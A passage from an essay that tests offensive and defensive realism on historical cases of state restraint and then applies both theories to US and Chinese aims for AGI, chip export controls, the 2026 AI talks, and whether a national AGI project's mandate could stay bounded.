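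If Elman is right, a state with strong rivals nearby can take little encouragement from the American example. The example also suggests that a great power may let a distant state become a hegemon even though, on Mearsheimer's theory, the great power will later have reason to regret it.

### Do aims grow with success?

If offensive realists are right, a state that is winning a war should start to want more than it went to war for. In *Fighting for more*, Labs (1994) studied why war aims expand, and in a 1997 article, *Beyond Victory*, he used offensive realism to explain the expansion. He argued that states enlarge their aims when the fighting gives them an opportunity to gain more power.

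In the Korean War, too, the United States expanded its aims when it saw an opportunity and reduced them when it met resistance. It intervened in June 1950 to save South Korea. After the landing at Inchon in September broke the North Korean army, the Truman administration decided to unify the whole peninsula. Then China entered the war and drove the Americans back, and by the middle of 1951 they were willing to settle for something close to the original border. But a defensive realist can point out that the larger aim brought in a new enemy and left the United States worse off than if it had stopped in September.

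Other winners have stopped early. After Prussia defeated the Austrian army at Königgrätz in 1866, Bismarck persuaded a reluctant king to make peace without taking territory from Austria. In 1991 the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and did not go on to Baghdad, although the Iraqi army could hardly have prevented it. Neither case is clear evidence that the winner was content, because Bismarck feared that France would intervene and President George H. W. Bush did not want to occupy Iraq.

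### Restraint after 1815

In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, Rendall (2006) examined several states that Mearsheimer had left out. He studied four crises between 1814 and 1840 and asked what kept the states most likely to start a major war from doing so. Mearsheimer's own standard for his theory was that historians should not find leaders "expressing satisfaction with the existing balance of power", especially if their state could have changed it. Rendall therefore compared what officials said in public with what they told each other in private.

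| Crisis | State that might have expanded | What held it back, in Rendall's view |
|---|---|---|
| Poland and Saxony, 1814–15 | Russia | Largely self-restraint |
| The Ottoman Empire, 1821–33 | Russia | Self-restraint in 1829, and both self-restraint and fear of a coalition in 1833 |
| Belgium, 1830 | Russia and Prussia | Fear of war with France, though Prussia did not want to fight anyway |
| Syria, 1840 | France | The four great powers opposing it |

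At the Congress of Vienna, Russia wanted to control Poland and its ally Prussia wanted Saxony. By a French estimate, Russia and Austria had about 300,000 troops each and Prussia had half as many. Britain was still fighting the United States, and France's new government might not have survived a war. Count Nesselrode, one of Russia's two foreign ministers, wrote privately that with Prussia and 500,000 men Russia could make Austria give in. Tsar Alexander nevertheless began to look for a compromise before Austria, Britain and France signed a defensive alliance against him on January 3, 1815.

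Rendall admits that the private evidence of Russian confidence is thin and that Russia was not rich enough to be a potential hegemon by Mearsheimer's criteria. Alexander also got most of what he wanted in Poland, so he had less reason to fight. The case counts against the assumption that states will take great risks for a chance to dominate their region, but it doesn't refute the theory.

Russia's restraint in 1829 is stronger evidence. Its army was approaching Constantinople, and neither Britain nor France was taking effective steps to stop it. Nesselrode later told Tsar Nicholas that "a single word from Your Majesty" could have erased the Ottoman Empire from the governments of Europe. But Nicholas preferred a weak Ottoman Empire to whatever might replace it. Another official, Dmitrii Dashkov, wrote that Russia needed secure borders and influence over its neighbors, and that it could get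 both more easily by preserving the empire.

The Russians did care about power. They expected to dominate Turkey after their victory, and they thought they would have to share its territory if it collapsed. Nesselrode also feared that the other great powers, though weak at the time, would eventually unite against Russia and start a general war. Mearsheimer could call this a sensible weighing of the consequences. But the danger was distant and vague, unlike the armies Germany faced in 1914, and a state that gives up a large gain for fear of such a danger wants less power than his theory requires.

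A year or two later, Nicholas wrote in an internal memorandum that Russia had nothing to fear and that "her frontiers are sufficient for her". At about that time, his armies were conquering the Caucasus. Rendall argues that this fits defensive realism, because defensive realists accept easy expansion against weak opponents and condemn only bids to dominate other great powers. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it means a state can be satisfied in the defensive realist sense and still be very dangerous to its weaker neighbors.

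Scholars also disagree about why the powers were so restrained in this period. Branislav Slantchev argues that the states able to upset the settlement of 1815 had no incentive to do so, while those able to defend it had reason to defend it. He sees no need to suppose that governments' goals had changed. Rendall thinks the character of rulers mattered as well. In 1840 much of France wanted war, but King Louis-Philippe hated it and feared that it would bring revolution.

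A state could be content without others recognizing it. Rendall thinks many people in the West mistook Russia for a greedy aggressor, and that their suspicion contributed to the Crimean War of 1853–56.

### Britain and the American Civil War

By intervening in the American Civil War, Britain might have stopped the United States from becoming the only state to achieve regional hegemony. Thompson (2007), in *The Case of the Missing Hegemon*, argues that offensive realism predicts British intervention because it would have protected Britain's cotton supply, trade and shipping and restrained a rising power. Thompson considers public opinion, divisions within Britain and the reluctance of democracies to fight one another, but doesn't think they explain enough. He concludes that Britain stayed out because it followed its precedents and conventions on nonintervention.

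Others explain the decision differently. Knott (2024), in *The Art of Avoiding Strategic Miscalculation*, gives much of the credit to a memorandum that the war secretary, George Cornewall Lewis, wrote in 1862. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a thesis based on the papers of diplomats and politicians, argues that Britain was never going to abandon neutrality and that its occasional threats were negotiating tactics. These accounts are hard to combine, because Lewis's memorandum could have prevented intervention only if the cabinet might otherwise have chosen it. Fiammenghi thinks Britain was already so secure that it did not need to risk intervening.

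If Fiammenghi is right, Britain behaved as a defensive realist would expect. If Mearsheimer is right that the British expected the North to win anyway, they simply saw no good opportunity. Thompson's explanation supports neither theory. In *War and Peace*, Rosecrance (2011) objects to Mearsheimer more generally that states sometimes do not use capabilities they clearly possess, for reasons that include ideology, democracy and economic ties. That objection would cover this case.

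### Two centuries of data

Statistical studies avoid relying on a few convenient cases. In *The Tragedy of Offensive Realism*, Valeriano (2009) tested offensive realism against the record of militarized conflict. He found that it described the actions of major powers less well than two rival theories, one based on norms and the other on the issues that states dispute. This counts against offensive realism, but Valeriano did not compare it with defensive realism.

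Rudloff (2013), in *Offensive Realism, Defensive Realism, and the Role of Constraints*, compared the two theories' predictions with the behavior of major powers. In his model, an offensive realist state spends all the resources it can spare on power, so it should do more as its economy grows. A defensive realist state spends only what it needs to be secure, and should do more when the threat to it grows. Rudloff measured resources by gross domestic product (GDP) and threat by the total military spending of all the other major powers. He tested whether changes in either one predicted what a state did about arms, alliances and armed disputes a year later. His data cover nine major powers from 1820 to 1916 and from 1946 to 2000, or 658 state-years (one state in one year).

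Neither theory fits the whole period well. Up to 1916, rising threats led states to spend more on arms and join more alliances, as defensive realism predicts. Economic growth did not have the effect that offensive realism predicts, and faster growth went with smaller increases in military spending. After 1945, states were less likely to leave their alliances when threats rose, which fits defensive realism, but they were also less likely to join new ones, which contradicts it. Neither theory explained well when states got into armed disputes.

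Rudloff concludes that defensive realism has more support, though only within particular periods. The support is modest. In the earlier period, an extra $1 billion of growth in other states' military spending led a state to add only $28 million more to its own. A reaction that weak could hardly drive an arms race like those in Richardson's model.

The result for alliances looks much larger. The probability that a state would join an alliance in a given year rose from 15 percent at the lowest level of threat to 76 percent at the highest. The highest level was a yearly increase of $221 billion in 2000 dollars, far more than the great powers together spent in a year before 1914. An increase that large must come from the first years of the First World War, which Rudloff includes in the earlier period, so the 76 percent figure is weak evidence of how states behaved in peacetime.

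Rudloff's measures may also make both theories look worse than they are. He counts allies' spending as part of the threat, so American arms spending during the Cold War makes Britain and France appear to be in more danger. That may explain some of the odd results after 1945. GDP is a poor measure of opportunity, because Mearsheimer expects a state to expand when it has a good chance of success, and a country can become richer while its neighbors become too strong to attack.

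Scholars have done less to test the offense-defense balance, which much of defensive realism relies on. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), the First World War has been both the main source and the main test of hypotheses about the balance. This makes it a weak test, since a theory will naturally fit the case that suggested it. Ted Hopf instead compared European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. The number of major powers competing for dominance changed between the two periods, but the offense-defense balance and the frequency of war did not, so Hopf thinks the balance better explains how often states went to war.

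### The United States without a rival

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the threat that the United States had armed against for more than forty years. A few months later, Pentagon officials drafted a planning document that aimed to prevent any new rival from emerging. The New York Times printed excerpts on March 8, 1992. Snyder writes that after heavy criticism, the government repudiated the draft "or at least" rewrote it.

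Posen finds that the United States kept its aim of preventing the rise of new peers. The Defense Guidance that the administration eventually issued recommended trying to do so, and he thinks American policy pursued this aim through the 1990s. Both political parties wanted NATO to expand and American forces to be far more capable than those of any other state or combination of states. In June 2001 the United States still had about a quarter of a million troops stationed abroad.

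Mearsheimer had predicted that American troops would leave Europe and Asia because no potential hegemon remained in either region. Posen replied that offensive realism, applied consistently, predicts what the United States actually did. It would have taken more than four other countries combined to match the American economy, unless the European Union is counted as a single power. According to Mearsheimer's theory, a state that far ahead should be tempted to extend its lead and keep potential rivals down. Posen thought the policy went well beyond what American security required, and he believed Mearsheimer agreed.

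Waltz expected other states to restore the balance of power. In a 1993 article that Fiammenghi quotes, he wrote that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But no coalition formed against the United States in the years that followed. Wohlforth's explanation, summarized in the International Security article *Unrest Assured*, was that American superiority was so great that it ended the contest for hegemony and gave the United States a reason to manage the security of other regions.

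Fiammenghi objects that realists can then never be wrong, because some version of realism predicts balancing and another predicts lasting hegemony. This is a problem for realism as a school, but each version can still be proved wrong. Mearsheimer's prediction about the troops was wrong for at least the first decade, and Waltz's prediction about balancing was at best slow to come true.

The United States was also less focused on preventing new rivals than the 1992 draft proposed. Its active-duty forces shrank from about 2 million people in 1990 to about 1.4 million in 1999, as one would expect of a country that felt safer. A government determined to prevent new peers would also have been unlikely to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization, as the United States did in 2001, because membership helped its most likely rival grow.

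After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States moved from containing one rival to preventing any rival from emerging, a goal with no obvious end. Anarchy may have caused this change, as offensive realists would say. But the armed services, their suppliers and many officials also had an interest in finding a new purpose, and the case does not show which influence mattered more.

### Satisfied or deterred?

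In nearly all of these cases of restraint, the state may have been satisfied or merely deterred. Its restraint is better evidence of satisfaction if its opponents were weak.

Suppose a historian thinks a state is equally likely to be satisfied or merely deterred. If its opponents are so strong that even a greedy state would hold back, its restraint does not change those odds. But if the opposition lapses, so that a deterred state would attack 80 percent of the time, and the state still holds back, the probability that it is satisfied rises to 83 percent. Russia's restraint in 1829 is therefore more informative than France's in 1840, when France faced four great powers at once.

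Such lapses are rare, and it is often unclear how complete they were. Nesselrode expected no immediate resistance in 1829 but worried about resistance later. A state can also have both reasons for restraint at once. Rendall thinks the balance of power was enough to restrain Prussia in 1830, but that Prussia would probably have held back even without it.

Private papers and military preparations can help to distinguish a government that is deterred from one that does not want to fight. A deterred government has reason to discuss the obstacles and to work on removing them. In 1840 the French prime minister, Adolphe Thiers, hoped to finish arming and then negotiate from strength, and his interior minister recalled that France could not have been ready for another eight or nine months. King Louis-Philippe also knew that France would lose, but he thought war was fatal even to the winner. Thiers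 was deterred, while the king mostly did not want to fight. France's policy depended on which of them prevailed, and the king forced Thiers out that October.

A state correctly judged to be satisfied may not stay satisfied for long. In 1830, Prussia's leaders did not want to conquer Germany. Bismarck became head of the Prussian government in 1862, and within nine years Prussia had fought three wars and united Germany under its own king.

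## What have the United States and China said they want from AGI, and how have they acted?

Historians learned what Tsar Nicholas and King Louis-Philippe wanted partly by reading their private papers. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can yet read such papers about their rivalry over AI, so the evidence consists of public statements and actions. Public statements may hide a government's real aims, but they show whether it has told its officials and companies when their work would be finished.

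### What American officials have asked for

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI companies, and the Pentagon to give its highest priority rating to the equipment those companies needed.

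Acquiring AGI is a goal that a program can complete. But the commission also spoke of "U.S. AGI leadership", which means being ahead of a rival. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both built AGI in the same month, the program would have acquired AGI without securing leadership, and Congress would have to decide which of the two goals it had wanted.

The commission did not propose anyone to certify that AGI had arrived. The Manhattan Project hardly needed a certifier, because a test explosion would show whether its bomb worked, but AGI has no such test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites researchers who think AGI already exists, as well as a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. If those researchers are right, the program could have closed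 soon after it opened. Under the commission's definition, however, it would continue as long as some person still did better at even one task.

A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet influenced American policy much. They thought the dominant view in Washington was that the United States should preserve a general technological advantage over China.

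The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely fits that description. It is about AI in general, and it begins by describing a race to "achieve global dominance". In a statement at the front, Trump calls on the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration compared this with the space race, but the race to the Moon ended when Apollo 11 landed, while maintaining dominance has no end point. The plan also contains more than 90 specific measures, such as faster permits for data centers, which agencies can complete without bringing the larger aim any closer to an end.

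The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is more concrete. The order compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and tells the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department also hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The energy secretary reports on progress to the president every year, though he is judging his own department's work. The order places the effort within "a race for global technology dominance", but does not tell anyone to build AGI.

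More recent US statements describe a lead without specifying its size. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States will continue to lead China "and all others". In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was treating the lead as a means to security, but he didn't say how much security would be enough or whether a smaller lead would provide it.

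The preference for an unlimited lead is older than the second Trump administration. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough and that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan was talking about computing in general, including chips and AI, not about AGI. But he explicitly replaced the goal of a fixed lead with the goal of the largest possible one, as offensive realists would expect of a great power that has met a serious rival.

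### What Chinese officials have asked for

In 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan. It set the goal that by 2030 the country's AI should be at a world-leading level and China should be the world's main center of AI innovation. Whether China meets this goal depends partly on other countries' progress, because "world-leading" is a relative position. The United States could also hold that position if the term means being among the leaders, but the two countries' aims are incompatible if it means being ahead of everyone.

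China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. American adoption has no effect on whether China meets these targets.

At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said the United States and China should ensure AI is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Requiring human control limits how a country may develop AI but doesn't set a point at which development should stop.

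| Statement | Kind of goal | Finishing condition | Who would certify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. commission, 2024 | Fixed deliverable and a margin | AGI; none for leadership | Nobody named |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A margin, or as much power as possible | None for dominance | Nobody named |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Fixed deliverables within a race for dominance | A working platform; doubled research productivity | Energy Department |
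| Trump and Bessent, 2026 | A margin | None | Nobody named |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Unclear, perhaps a margin | World-leading AI by 2030 | Nobody named |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Fixed deliverables | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | Chinese government |

No statement in the table defines a level of safety that would be enough, which is the kind of goal defensive realists think states can usually reach. An official could have written, for example, that the country needs AI good enough to protect its power grid and nuclear command system against a rival's best possible attack. Two countries could meet such a goal at the same time.

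### Is anyone running a national AGI project?

As of December 2026, neither country is known to have a single national AGI project. Competing private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most advanced American systems, and China's leading developers are also competing companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Rendall and colleagues observe that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. A government could be hiding a project, but one large enough to compete with these companies would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to conceal.

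Both governments support AI development without directing all of it. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave four American companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, far less than technology companies spend on data centers every year. The Genesis Mission is a national project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research.

So no government has yet had to decide when a national AGI project would stop. The statements above show what such a project's mandate might look like if officials wrote it in the language they use now. Private companies have no national mandate and continue as long as investors and customers pay them, so a government's declaration that the country was safe would make little difference to them.

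### Selling chips to a rival

Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. An offensive realist would predict this, since the controls weaken a rival. A defensive realist could predict it too, if the government feared that Chinese AI would endanger American security.

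In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was several times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, though it was not the company's best chip. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of these controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

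On the simplest version of offensive realism, the decision is a mistake because it helps a rival catch up. But a state seeking relative power may also want its rival to depend on it. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument for selling China the weaker H20 chip, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack".

It can also be unclear whether a sale reduces a lead. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 20. A sale gives the Chinese companies 10 more units, and the profits pay for 20 more American ones. The American companies now have four times as much computing power as the Chinese companies instead of five, but the gap has grown from 80 units to 90. If quantity alone decides who wins, the gap may matter more. If the danger is that the Chinese companies will cross some threshold,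 such as being able to train a model that finds military secrets, their total of 30 units matters more than either the ratio or the gap.

China has been reluctant to buy American AI chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips arrived in August, and that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. A month later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips were still not moving. The two accounts conflict, but if any chips were arriving, there were few. In November, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese orders remained scarce because China was trying to build its own chips, in which he thought it was probably many years behind.

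China was giving up computing power in the short run to avoid depending on its rival. Both theories predict this, because under anarchy a supplier may cut off supplies. Asia Times found that Chinese commentators agreed further American controls would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls slow China at first but reduce American influence over it later.

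On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the administration tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centers abroad. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts exports to data centers that provide such access, and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in reply.

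The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, on the ground that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is modest evidence for defensive realism. An offensive realist might advise holding back China's whole economy, because wealth can later pay for weapons, but a government with that aim would have less reason to exempt these systems. The exemption may be difficult to enforce, though, because Alibaba, which runs online shops, and ByteDance, which runs social media, also train advanced AI models.

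### Talking to a rival

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They signed nothing on AI in May, when relations were tense. Around that time, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries held an AI dialogue just before the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The Biden administration had held a similar meeting in Geneva in 2024. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*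 that they left it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The dialogue is therefore not evidence that either government is planning for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

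Trump wrote on the day of the talks that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks about human control suggest that he was at least somewhat more willing to set limits. Kratsios supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

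BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. However, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

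The most specific result reported was about weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This appears to extend a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

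Glaser's version of defensive realism predicts agreements like these, because both countries would be safer if a malfunctioning system could not start a war by itself. Mearsheimer can also explain them, since he allows for cooperation that doesn't harm a great power's security. Bessent thought the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" for AI supremacy, which is why an offensive realist would find it unremarkable.

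The talks also reveal little about either country's intentions. A state gives up so little by agreeing to a channel for reporting incidents that even a greedy state in Kydd's model would do it, at least until there was an incident it preferred to hide. An agreement that required the leading country to give up some of its lead, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, verified by inspections, would be stronger evidence. Neither government has offered one. Mearsheimer would have trouble explaining it if the United States accepted such a limit while it was ahead.

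Still, the AI safety channel may be useful even if it proves nothing about intentions, because two states that expect to compete for decades have good reason to prepare for accidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### Did American interests create the race?

Both theories assume that a government's aims are a response to danger from abroad. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk and governance at Cambridge, offers a different explanation for American aims. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence for lasting geopolitical dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

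Rendall and colleagues largely agree with him. (Matthew Rendall also wrote the study of Russian and French restraint after 1815.) They think some of the people who describe a race believe in it and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than most officials do and profit from policies that favor it. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Others in the industry who don't run large companies have made similar arguments. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wants the United States to build a lead and use part of it for safety.

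This resembles Jack Snyder's account of how small groups with an interest in expansion persuade a country that it needs to expand. The AI Action Plan looks somewhat like a bargain between such groups. AI developers would get fewer regulations, data center builders would get faster permits, and chip and software companies would get government help with exports to allies. Each group can support the whole plan because it gets something, and the goal of "global dominance" is broad enough to justify every part.

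But the companies' interests differ, since Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while American developers that compete with Chinese ones may prefer that it stop. These differences can explain why American policy on the H200 has been inconsistent, which is harder to explain with a theory that treats the state as a single actor. The November rule supports this reading. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes open divisions within the administration, where Bessent had challenged Lutnick over the issue. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department, which normally regulates such exports, issued it.

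There is some evidence that influential people in China want AGI, so the danger may be partly real even if a lobby exaggerates it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase may mean AGI or just AI with many uses. A month earlier Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, had proposed that China give AGI the same importance it once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite. His proposal closely resembles the American commission's proposed Manhattan Project. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

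This evidence only partly weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. A Chinese company may want superintelligence for the same commercial reasons as an American one, and an institute director who asks for a national program would benefit from it. Neither shows that the Chinese government is seeking lasting dominance. Its published targets are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and its AGI ambitions would be compatible with wanting to keep up with the United States.

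China's public silence about a race is also weak evidence that it isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously seem to be trying to reach superintelligence first "at any rate in public". A country that is behind has little to gain from announcing that it intends to win, because doing so would encourage its rival to speed up and to tighten export controls. As with China in the early 2000s, a contented government and an ambitious one could both have good reason to behave the same way.

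Even if American companies did invent the race, they might not be able to end it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing because Americans say that it already is. American officials would then be right to worry about China, and the competition could continue after the companies stopped lobbying. One way to tell whether lobbying or anarchy better explains American aims is to see whether those aims change when different interests gain influence in Washington. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead and Trump wants unchallenged dominance, which suggests that the broad aim has so far survived a change of party. That fits a response to anarchy, although many of the same companies have lobbied both administrations.

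## Would a national AGI project's mandate stay bounded if offensive realism is right?

An offensive realist would say that Sullivan and Trump both wanted a commanding lead because anarchy makes great powers want one. If so, whether a national AGI project could ever finish its work depends on how AI adds to a state's power. If AI adds power gradually, the project has no end point, because rivals keep catching up. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the project's end point would be world domination.

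Mearsheimer's five assumptions do not mention AI, so any implications for it have to be inferred. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, infers some of them by considering how two states that maximize relative power, as Mearsheimer describes, would behave if AI improved slowly or very fast. But the post is about the likelihood of war, and applying the theory to when a national AGI project would stop requires a further inference.

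### If AI adds to power gradually

In the post's slow scenario, several AGIs of roughly similar ability exist at once, and rival states remain competitive. The post draws on Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that arms races over quality are less likely to end in war than races over quantity. A state that builds more battleships than its rival may gain a lasting lead, while a breakthrough in quality can change which state is ahead. That may be good for peace, but a state that could lose its lead to the next breakthrough has little reason to stop working.

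Suppose a project adds *a* months to a state's lead each year, while its rival makes up a fraction *c* of the lead each year by copying, spying and learning what is possible. The lead settles at *a*/*c* months. If the rival makes up a third of the lead each year, the state has to add 4 months a year to stay 12 months ahead. If it closes the project, its lead falls to 8 months after one year and to less than 4 after three. Even a state that wanted only a 12-month margin would have to keep the project open. The state Mearsheimer describes would want a larger margin if it could get one.

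Mearsheimer thinks a state cannot know how large a lead would make it safe, and with AI the government would also find it hard to tell how far ahead it was. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

Each finished system would therefore give the state a reason to build another. If the project delivered an AI that could find flaws in a rival's military networks, the rival would repair the flaws and build a similar AI. The state would then want a better AI for attack and another to protect its own networks.

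An offensive realist state still limits its military spending, because a ruined economy would weaken it later. This restrains most arms programs, since a battleship produces nothing, but AI may be different. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect large numbers of AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country's stock of advanced chips could help determine its wealth. If they are right, a larger project might pay for itself, and expense would slow an AI race less than it slows arms races in Richardson's model.

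They also describe an intermediate possibility, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure. This would be an enormous gain in power, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. An offensive realist government would have no reason to close the project at that stage, because it would still lack the only position that Mearsheimer thinks would make global hegemony possible.

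### If superintelligence could disarm a rival

That position is clear-cut nuclear superiority, Mearsheimer's exception to the rule that no state can dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues call something very similar a "strategic monopoly", and many writers on AI call it a decisive strategic advantage.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning of people who expect such an advantage, and call it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI first takes over most of the work of AI research, so that progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers. The leading state then pulls away, because better AI does better research. It uses its AI to develop weapons that nobody else can counter, and can use them to neutralize its rivals' defenses while losing little itself. In the simple model, this would make *c* negative,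 so the lead would grow on its own. Rendall and colleagues think the first stage may arguably have begun, because so much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

Faster progress also makes the same lead worth more. If AI capability doubles every year, a state that is six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same six months makes the state's AI 64 times as capable. (Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrations.)

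According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a country racing to superintelligence probably has an end state in mind, perhaps enough military advantage to "effectively take over the world". The paper opposes this strategy. It also lists what a decisive strategic advantage would look like as an open research question, so a government would have trouble writing the end state into a mandate.

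A national AGI project would still have work to do after gaining the advantage, because a six-month lead may disappear once progress slows and the rival catches up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as including the ability to sustain it indefinitely, which no government could confirm in advance. A state that doubted it could stay ahead would have to use its lead while it lasted, by disarming its rivals or forcing them to close their own projects. Mearsheimer thinks a state that can achieve hegemony should do so at once. The project's mandate would thus grow from research into a campaign against other great powers.

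After winning, the state would have to prevent successors. A regional hegemon watches for peers in other regions, while a global hegemon would have to watch everywhere. Amadori and colleagues explain that, in the dominance doctrine, the winner could stop all other AI programs by threats or by force. They compare the result with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

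Preserving a monopoly on superintelligence might become harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A state might then have to monitor ordinary computers to keep its monopoly, whereas a state preserving a nuclear monopoly could concentrate on uranium and the few plants able to enrich it.

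The hegemon could perhaps stop developing AI and only police it. This would resemble Mearsheimer's advice that the United States could shrink its army as long as it watched for new rivals. But stopping would be safe only if the hegemon's existing AI could defeat anything a hidden laboratory might build. If the hegemon wasn't sure of that, it would have a reason to continue its research. So even if hegemony allowed an offensive realist's project to finish its research, the state would still have to keep working to stay secure.

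### From anarchy to hierarchy

Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, connected Mearsheimer's theory with AI and global hegemony several years before governments began talking about racing to AGI. He discusses Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and considers it very likely that states will use AI for war. *Book review AI safety and security*, which covers the anthology containing his chapter, objects that the argument would apply to any highly destructive weapon. It probably would, but this is a weak objection because Mearsheimer's exception covers any weapon that disarms a state's rivals.

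Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, remark that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". This would remove the anarchy on which offensive realism depends. Other states could then call on a higher authority for help, but that authority would be the state that had disarmed them. The dominant state would have no great powers left to fear, so under the theory it would no longer have a reason to accumulate power against them.

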